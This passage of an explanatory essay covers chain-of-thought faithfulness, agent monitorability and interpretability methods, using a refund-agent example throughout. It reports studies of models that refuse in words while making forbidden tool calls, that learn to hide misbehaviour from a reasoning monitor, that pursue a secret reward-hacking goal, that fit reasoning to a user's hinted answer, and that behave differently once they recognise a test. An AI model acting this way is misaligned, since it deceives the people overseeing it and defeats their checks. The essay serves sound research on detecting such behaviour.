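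Barez and colleagues defend faithfulness against the objection that it is too strict a standard because humans also rationalise their decisions. They reply that courts and employers can check a person's account against documents, while users often accept a model's account without such checks. They also point out that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers can examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. These are good reasons to want independent checks, but they don't show that current methods can supply them.

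Barez and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% treat the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. The overall percentage is approximate because GPT-4o classified most of the papers from excerpts, but the mistake of relying on unverified reasoning is clearly not rare.

### When an agent's words and tool calls differ

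Reviewers can check more with an agent than with a chatbot, because the harness records what the agent did. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) uses poker to separate the link between reasoning and stated decision from the link between stated decision and action.

The second link was very reliable. When the models wrote their decision on a labelled line, it differed from their action in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although DeepSeek-Reasoner included the line in only 62% of its responses. When a simple program extracted the decision from ordinary prose instead, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. The program often picked the wrong option from sentences that compared several, such as when a model considered calling before deciding to raise. Errors in extracting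 decisions from free text can therefore look like unfaithful reasoning.

The link from reasoning to decision was weaker. In a separate test, the agent had to state its chance of winning, the minimum chance needed to justify a call, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance at 42% and the minimum at 16.7%. It stated that it should raise if its chance was more than five points above the minimum. It then called instead of raising, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength".

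Haiku's decision differed from a simple reference strategy in 731 of 1,928 cases. Wang could interpret 653 of these, and in 218 of them (33.4%) Haiku failed to follow a rule it had just stated. It was too cautious in 217 of those 218. Difficulty with arithmetic alone should have produced mistakes in both directions, so a tendency towards caution evidently influenced the decisions, although the stated rule didn't mention it. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, such failures fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. These failures accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors, so the pattern depends on the model.

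The shop could run a similar check by requiring the agent to enter the delivery date, the rule and the decision in separate fields. Ordinary software could then compare the fields with each other and with the tool call, and any mismatch would reveal a problem. Matching fields would not prove that the stated reasons were the real ones, because a model that settled on the refund first and then filled in suitable fields would also pass.

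An agent's words are a less reliable guide to its actions when someone is trying to misuse it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and law, and tried to make them retrieve data they were supposed to protect. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules but also queried patient data and exported a document. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised.

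Refusals were scored from the text that the model wrote after its last tool call, so some may have come after the model had already retrieved the data. Refusing after retrieving the data would be a different failure from refusing while making the call, but it would mislead a reviewer just as badly. The tools were simulated and returned whatever data they held, so the figures measure attempts rather than real leaks. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the amount of private information in the models' answers, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. A shop that wants to stop such calls has to check the calls themselves, regardless of the accompanying text.

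### Predicting behaviour from the text

Reasoning text can be useful as a warning without being a faithful explanation. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can predict an agent's behaviour from its text. Suppose the refund agent tends to write "this is a valued customer" before it issues a refund that the policy doesn't allow. An employee can use the phrase as a warning sign even if it had no effect on the decision. Conversely, an accurate account of every cause could be too long or technical for any employee to use.

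The shop can measure monitorability by having a second model read only the agent's reasoning texts and predict which refunds break the policy, then comparing those predictions with what the agent did. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds break the policy, and the second model flags 16 of them, along with 49 of the 980 proper refunds. It catches 80% of the bad refunds with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 16 of its 65 flags (about 25%) are correct. The second model could get these results even if the texts don't give the agent's real reasons.

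Monitoring is most promising where misbehaviour takes planning, because the agent may have to write the plan down. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models' reasoning text showed that they were cheating on programming tasks. Baker and colleagues also found that monitoring can stop working if developers use the monitor in training. When they rewarded models for reasoning that passed the monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking text and continued to misbehave.

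Monitorability can also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A shop that reads its agent's reasoning for warning signs would therefore need to measure monitorability again whenever it changed models, using actions whose outcomes it already knew.

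## Tracing a decision inside the model

When an agent's reasoning text leaves out the real cause of a decision, the computation that produced the text may still contain signs of it. Looking for them requires access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anthropic studies its own Claude models this way, and other researchers use smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

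### Splitting internal activity into features

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that gradually change it. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can carry information about a kettle mentioned earlier. A block of artificial neurons then processes the numbers for each token separately.

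Reading neurons one at a time explains little, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents "kettle" as (1, 0), "damage" as (0, 1) and "refund" as (0.7, 0.7). Activity of (0.7, 0.7) could mean refund, or a mixture of kettle and damage. If only a few concepts are usually active at once, refund is the better guess.

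Researchers automate this guess by training a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a large stock of directions, called features. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. No one specifies the concepts in advance. After training, people read the passages in which each feature is most active and give it a label such as "Texas" or "number ending in 6".

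In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The network predicts the neuron blocks' outputs from their inputs, so it can replace them in the computation. On average, about 235 features were active for each token.

### Building an attribution graph

A list of active features doesn't show which of them mattered. An attribution graph adds the influences between them. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one output token at a time:

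1. They replace the neuron blocks with the features, which gives a more readable substitute for the model.
2. They run the original model on the same prompt and add whatever the substitute missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their original values. On this prompt, the corrected substitute now gives exactly the original output.
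3. They compute each feature's direct influence on later features, which is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the input of "Texas".
4. They prune the graph. If one feature supplies half of another's input, and that one supplies 40% of the output's, the first has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along this path. Adding up all paths gives each feature's total influence, and the software keeps the features and error nodes that account for about 80% of it. This removes roughly nine in ten.
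5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They suppress or boost these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

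The intervention matters because the substitute could reach the same output as the original by a different route. Some of these tests are easy to pass, because the way the researchers define features and intervene nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. Testing whether the knock-on effects also match is more informative. Across 20 prompts, the influence the graphs predicted between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the feature pairs.

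### How Haiku added 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two main routes to this answer, running in parallel.

One route estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

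Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of each group's activity. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the last digit it would get by adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The evidence supports the two routes well, but the graph doesn't predict every result.

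Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, because the model did combine the final digits. But the graph contains no carrying step, and Haiku didn't mention the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, and that its explanation imitates those in its training data.

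Barez and colleagues class this as a "latent shortcut" and describe such explanations as "lossy, not false". That description seems slightly generous here, because Haiku's explanation adds a carrying step to the traced method as well as leaving part of the method out. The graph is incomplete, though, so it can't entirely rule out that Haiku also carried the 1 in some form.

### Working backwards from a planted answer

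In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues studied the reasoning that Haiku wrote before it answered, comparing a problem it could solve with two it couldn't.

| Problem | Method in the reasoning text | Method in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the square root of 0.64 | Take the square root of 64 | The same |
| Uses the cosine of 23423 | Use a calculator | Apparently a guess; Haiku had no calculator |
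| Uses the cosine of 23423, and the user claims to have got 4 by hand | Find the cosine, then multiply by 5 | Divide 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then present 0.8 as the cosine |

In the last problem, the "4" from the user's message and the "5" from the coming multiplication both fed into a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Haiku had chosen the cosine to fit the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone checking loosely might have accepted 0.8.

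Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" in the real model moved its answer away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the answer the user claimed to have found. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In the square root problem, Haiku still worked out the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the user's number is a counterfactual replay, which a shop could run without access to the model's internals. The replay would show that the hint determined the answer. The graph also shows how the hint did this, and which line of the reasoning the model made up to fit. It doesn't show why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find. Someone reviewing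 an agent's refund often doesn't have a clear idea of what to expect.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

For Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7%, meaning it missed about a fifth of the variation in what the neuron blocks produced. The missing part could be irrelevant or crucial to a decision, so this figure doesn't measure what share of the reasons were missed. When the model refused a disguised request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

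Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute for an 18-layer research model without the corrections from step 2, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They had excluded tokens that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which it predicted with more than 80% confidence.

Pruning removes more. The table shows one graph from the 18-layer model at four settings. "Completeness" measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the important input to each node comes from features that remain in the graph.

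| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes fairly quickly, but a graph that small leaves out a lot of what produced the answer.

The graphs also include only active features, which makes it hard to explain why something did not happen. If the PocketOS agent had a feature that inclined it to ask before deleting a volume, and another feature suppressed it, an ordinary graph of the deletion would not show the suppressed feature. A researcher would have to guess which feature was missing, or compare the run with one in which the agent did ask.

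### Changing a choice before the model acts on it

The interventions used to check a graph can also change a decision. Steering boosts or suppresses chosen features while the model runs. Activation patching records activity from one run and inserts it into another. A researcher with access to the refund agent's model could record its activity on a message without the remark about the customer's large audience, then insert part of that activity into a run with the remark. If the chance of a refund fell, the replaced activity probably carried some of the remark's influence.

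Changing a choice that the model has represented but not yet carried out is the internal counterpart of withdrawing a proposal. Lindsey and colleagues' clearest example is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned ending in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

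In the couplet, the intervention changed the final word only when applied at the line break. Someone who wanted to reverse an agent's choice this way would likewise have to find the point at which the model represents it. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, either because the model had not planned the others or because the replacement model used for the analysis lacked the right features. Steering the model also can't reverse a refund that the harness has already sent.

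Steering can also weaken a general tendency. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. As a result, when a user asked for poetry, the model sometimes added a cheerful verse about its own poem. Suppressing the features related to those flaws cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In 50 sampled answers to a question about law schools, the same suppression cut irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and advice to vote from 56% to zero.

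These interventions have several side effects and complications:

- **Unnatural strength.** Setting a feature to zero is often not enough. Researchers had to push features to negative values, and in one language experiment they used six times the normal activity.
- **Loss of quality.** With "green" injected, a poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude" continued "who tried to be helpful and green". The line has the requested ending but no rhyme and little sense.
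- **Shared features.** The feature for adding digits that end in 6 and 9 also helps Haiku predict the year in a journal citation. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so a lasting change made to fix arithmetic could damage references.
- **Reversed effects.** After a disguised prompt had led Haiku to start writing bomb-making instructions, the researchers suppressed its "new sentence" features. With attention held fixed, the model refused more directly. With attention free to adjust, it carried on with the instructions.

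The reversed effect is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use steering as a safety control, because they would have predicted the wrong effect in normal use from a test with fixed attention. Effects also become harder to predict further from the intervention. One layer later, the directions of the change in the substitute and the real model had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

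Patching can sometimes repair a mistake. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two steps, like the one about Dallas. Models often failed because they completed the first step too late. If "Texas" appears only in a late layer, too few layers remain to find "Austin". Back-patching copies the late activity into an earlier layer and reruns the layers after it, somewhat like a rollback that keeps the useful part of the failed attempt. This corrected some of the errors.

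### Reading the words that a model is ready to say

Building an attribution graph for even one token takes a lot of work. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a quicker method, the "Jacobian lens", in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It ranks the words that a model's activity makes it more likely to say, now or later.

To build the lens, they measure how a small change at a given layer affects the model's final layer. They average this effect over many token positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then computes

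word scores = *W* × *J* × activity

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final activity into scores for each possible token. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, as opposed to effects specific to one prompt.

The listed words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that it had internally flagged them as a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model through text it reads. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even when the output did not express them. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

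A word on the list is a lead that still needs a causal test. To test causation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two words in the model's activity and left the rest unchanged. They also removed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested. In some cases, the model then behaved maliciously where it had not before. This suggests that recognising the test had suppressed the behaviour. It also shows that removing one internal concept can make an agent more dangerous.

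For the refund agent, a researcher could use the lens to look for words such as "influencer" or "publicity" while the model reads the customer's message, then suppress them and count the refunds. If the words don't appear, the customer's remark could still have had an effect. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, although the paper includes extensions for longer phrases, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens also misses most of the model's features. When researchers suppress the features it does capture, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, so a bias that works through this automatic processing could go undetected.

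### Models that describe activity in sentences

A list of words still needs interpretation, so several groups train models to describe activity in full sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, designed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model turns a piece of activity into an English description. A second model receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable at first, so both models start by learning from examples that pair a piece of activity with Claude's summary of the text before it.

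The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ natural variation in the activity)

If the activity varies by 100 units and the reconstruction misses by 25, the score is 75%. A high score shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activity, but the description can still be false. If the first model writes "the customer is angry" whenever a refund is likely, and the second model learns to rebuild "refund likely" from that sentence, the score will be high even when the customer is calm. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions make verifiably false claims about the input and that further training does not reduce the rate.

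*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an earlier result by Chalnev that shows the same gap. Descriptions from a similar system identified the right piece of activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activity sorted it into categories better than the descriptions did. Chalnev concluded that the matching mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

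A describing model can also add information from its own training. If the activity contains something about the Eiffel Tower, the description may mention Paris whether or not the original model represented the city. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that describing models may need training on the same kind of data as the model they inspect, which would make sense if they rely on their own knowledge. Some tests of these systems are also too easy, because a model can pass them using the text of the conversation, without access to any activity.

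A better test is whether the descriptions can reveal something that isn't in the conversation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Where the text was identical for models with different secrets, the descriptions still named each model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, so the describing model must have got the word from the activity. This is good evidence that such descriptions can reveal hidden content, but it doesn't show that the other statements in them are true. Someone who didn't know there was a secret word would also have to notice it among many other claims.

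In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of secret-keeping models. They subtracted the original model's activity from the altered model's and had the autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the altered models, and training the autoencoder further on such differences improved its results on models outside the training set. A developer could use this method to look for unexpected changes after retraining an agent's model.

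Another approach is to train a model on questions with checkable answers. One question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is which inputs activate a given direction. If the direction responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris, "city names" is a good answer, and a researcher can test it on Madrid. This test is more informative than a reconstruction score, but it doesn't establish what the model uses the direction for.

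### From a word to a choice of tool

Lindsey and colleagues traced words and numbers, but a reviewer of an agent wants to know why it chose one tool over another. In principle the same method works for tool calls, because they are also text. A researcher could build a graph for the token at which the refund agent names the refund tool instead of the email tool.

That graph might explain little. By this point the agent has already written in its reasoning that a refund is due, so the tool's name may mostly repeat an earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues show this problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

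Choosing from a list of tools also resembles answering a multiple-choice question, which the method handles badly. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active just after "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which happened through attention. The researchers had to run separate experiments to find features that mark correct answers.

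A more promising place to start is the sentence in the reasoning where a refund becomes likely. The researcher could find it by having the model continue from each sentence many times, as Du and colleagues did with mathematics problems. The researcher could then trace that sentence and suppress any features related to the customer's audience. If the refund rate was then lower across, say, 50 runs, and suppressing unrelated features equally strongly had no such effect, the researcher would have good evidence that the audience influenced the choice of tool.

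### What it would take to trace a whole run

Suppose the refund agent reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in one run. The table compares this run with a ten-token prompt that produces one new token. It assumes 235 active features per token, as in Haiku, and a model with nine billion weights.

| | Ten-token prompt | 5,000-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2,350 | About 1.2 million |
| Possible influences between them | About 1.4 million | About 350 billion |
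| Computing time on one high-end processor | Under a second, in theory | About 30 hours |
| Graphs to interpret | 1 | 1,000 |
| Time for a person to interpret them | 1–2 hours | 1,000–2,000 hours |

The computing time is based on an assumed one backward pass for each active feature, at about two operations per weight and token. Each pass covers only the tokens up to the feature's position, an average of 2,500 for the long run. The total is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and one processor performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ an hour, judging by Ameisen and colleagues' estimates. The work grows with the square of the run's length, so a run ten times as long would take about 3,000 hours. The researchers can reduce this by computing only the most influential parts of each graph. They also have to train the substitute first, which they estimate would take about 3,800 processor-hours for a model of this size.

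Human labour is the larger obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a good graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting checks on the real model. At that rate, interpreting every token the agent wrote would take one person seven to fifteen months of full-time work. If the success rate stayed at a quarter, about 750 of the 1,000 graphs would still yield no satisfying explanation.

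The shop doesn't need to trace every token. Tracing the ten that mattered most would take 10 to 20 hours, and the shop could expect to explain two or three of them well. But if the decision depended on all ten and the successes were independent, the chance of explaining every one would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. These figures come from short prompts, and longer prompts probably make the graphs harder to read.

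People have to choose which token to trace, label the features, group related ones and design the interventions, all of which are hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. Even so, they made numerous mistakes when labelling features for simple addition from examples of text. They mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They noticed the error only because they could test the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, an exhaustive test that is not possible for a feature labelled "valued customer".

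## Why no complete and faithful explanation is guaranteed

Faster computers and more staff would make a refund agent's run easier to trace, but some obstacles would remain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers can already observe and change a neural network's activity far more freely than neuroscientists can a brain's. Even this access doesn't guarantee an explanation that is complete, faithful and short enough to read.

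### Different circuits with the same output

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. Researchers test a proposed circuit by fixing everything outside it at some neutral value and comparing its output with the full model's. More than one circuit can pass this test for the same behaviour.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network with two yes/no inputs and six components. For the refund agent, the inputs could be whether the customer has a large audience and whether the kettle is damaged. The network combines its components with "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives yes when exactly one of two values is yes.

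- Component 1 reports whether the kettle is damaged.
- Components 2 and 3 both report whether the audience is large.
- Components 4 and 5 both report whether the answers to those two questions differ.
- Component 6 always reports no.

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the full network gives a refund exactly when the kettle is damaged. Two much smaller circuits give refunds in exactly the same cases.

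| Large audience | Damaged | Component 1 alone | Components 2 and 4 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No XOR no = no | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No XOR yes = yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes XOR yes = no | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes XOR no = yes | Yes |

A researcher who found the first circuit would report that the network ignores the audience, while one who found the second would report that it takes the audience into account and then corrects for it. Switching off single components in the full network doesn't show which report is right, because switching off any of the first five changes the output for at least one customer.

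Larger models have the same problem, though it may be less serious than it looks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control set. They then ran an automatic circuit search three times per set in each of five small language models.

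The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the search apparently found interchangeable versions of one computation, so these differences don't by themselves show that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with the other bands, and repeated searches within one band produced different circuits. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

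To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in these models, but they compared whole components, so they could have missed differences between individual features or token positions.

This is a good reply when the circuits differ only in their wiring. It doesn't help with the refund example, where the two accounts disagree about whether the network uses the audience. Makou and colleagues also cite an exhaustive search of toy models that found multiple interpretations, as well as multiple circuits, that met the usual criteria.

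Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. They also need to test exactly the circuit they found. Many studies instead test with every outgoing connection of the selected components left in, which raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in this experiment.

### A test that any account can pass

Researchers often want a simple algorithm rather than a wiring diagram, such as "check the date, check the fault, and refund if both are fine". Causal abstraction is the formal test of whether such an algorithm matches a network. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables such that, for every permitted change,

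translation of (the network's state after the change) = the algorithm's state after the matching change

Suppose the refund agent receives one covered complaint after nine days and another after 90. A researcher runs the model on the first complaint, but replaces the activity that supposedly represents "within 30 days" with the corresponding activity from the second. According to the algorithm, the model should now refuse the refund. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model does what the algorithm predicts.

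The result depends on how complex the mapping is allowed to be. The simplest mapping assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear mapping can also use directions that run across many neurons, like the features in an attribution graph. A non-linear mapping can rearrange the activity in any reversible way.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem covers swaps of the kind just described and has five conditions:

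1. It must be possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In each layer, every possible output has some internal state that produces it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because a complex enough mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since each layer retains the whole input, the mapping can identify the input, calculate whatever variables the algorithm needs, and pick an internal state that leads to the required output. The refund agent would then pass the test both for an algorithm that checks the date first and for one that checks the fault first.

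A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. A program is given two pairs of shapes and must return true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. One program compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. Another compares the first pair, but works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. The second program never compares the second pair on its own, but a mapping can recover that comparison from the first pair's result and the final answer, so the second program counts as an implementation of the first.

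The philosophers Putnam (in 1988) and Searle (in 1992) argued that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. Later definitions added causal requirements to prevent this. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger version of the old argument.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also tested how far the problem extends in practice. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the order of the names and outputs the one that isn't repeated. With a non-linear mapping, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the apparent ability must have come from the mapping rather than the model.

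Some mappings were harder to find. On a task with pairs of shapes, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear mapping, probably because the mapping network was too small. On the task with the names, the mapping also failed when the test sentences contained names missing from its training data. A perfect mapping may exist in theory even if no one can learn one that works on new cases.

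Linear mappings are a natural restriction, and their scores followed the language model's actual ability more closely as it learned. But this restriction assumes that the model represents its concepts linearly, which isn't always true, and it still allows some false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable that a researcher expects. It also reports that a more flexible mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

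A perfect match also does not establish where the model stores each variable. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026), that requires a stricter definition, in which each variable has its own separate block of the network.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still consider causal abstraction useful, because a successful mapping gives a researcher a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases, and that a contrived mapping probably won't. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear mappings helped predict behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison that switched to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. For the refund agent, a researcher could find the "within 30 days" variable using complaints about kettles and then test it on complaints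 about lamps.

### Recovering the input doesn't explain the decision

The theorem's second condition is that the network is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same internal state. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers, the design behind most language models, when their weights are still random. The proof assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them. Sutter and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Morris and colleagues as evidence that the condition nearly holds in practice. The study examined how much of a text is revealed by its embedding, the list of numbers a model produces to represent the text.

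If a model is injective, someone with its weights can in principle recover the input from its internal states. Because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, they can search for the input one token at a time. For a 5,000-token input and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would take at most 5,000 × 50,000, or 250 million, trials, compared with 50,000^5,000 for trying every possible text of that length.

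The shop could recover the customer's name, her order number and the remark about her audience from the agent's internal state, whether or not any of them affected the refund. It would then know what its agent had read, which a good log records anyway, but not which parts mattered.

Injectivity makes causal explanation harder in one respect. Because the state contains everything about the input, a researcher can find signs of almost any variable in it, including variables the model never uses. To show that the model uses a variable, the researcher has to change that variable and see whether the decision changes.

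### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

A reviewer would prefer the smallest circuit that accounts for a refund, because it would be easiest to read. Finding it by testing every subset of components is infeasible, since a network with 1,000 components has 2^1,000, or about 10^301, subsets.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no method can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. In an earlier conference paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported that the task remains hard even after many practical obstacles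 are removed, and that it is also "inapproximable". In general, this means that no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one in every case.

These results concern the worst case. A particular trained model may be much easier to search, and a fast method may find its smallest circuit, but the researcher would have no general guarantee that it is the smallest.

Weaker guarantees are much cheaper. Hadad and colleagues compare several, which the six-component example illustrates.

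| Guarantee | Example circuit | Approximate checks for 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| At least one component is necessary | Components 1 to 5 | 10 |
| Every component is necessary, if removed alone | Components 1, 2 and 3 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| No other matching circuit has fewer components | Component 1 | 10^301, by trying every subset |

In the middle row, a reasonable search keeps components 2 and 3 because removing either one alone breaks the circuit, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. The resulting diagram contains two components that respond to the customer's audience, which a reviewer could easily mistake for favouritism.

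A circuit also has to match the model on more than a few examples. Hadad and colleagues used software that proves a match across a whole range of inputs, instead of checking a sample. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input could break the match for circuits found by sampling. But they worked with standard image models from verification research, and verifying a language model agent would be a much larger problem.

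Reviewing a refund does not require the smallest circuit. A larger one can still show that the audience affected the decision, if someone tests this in the original model.

### What a short explanation leaves out

An explanation short enough to read in a minute can't list every cause of a decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that the refund agent adds up points and gives a refund when the total is above 10. The cracked lid is worth five points, the delivery date three and the large audience one. Twenty details of the customer's wording are worth 0.1 points each. The total is 11, so she gets her refund.

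| Causes named | Number | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Lid and date | 2 | 73% |
| Lid, date and audience | 3 | 82% |
| The same three and ten details of wording | 13 | 91% |
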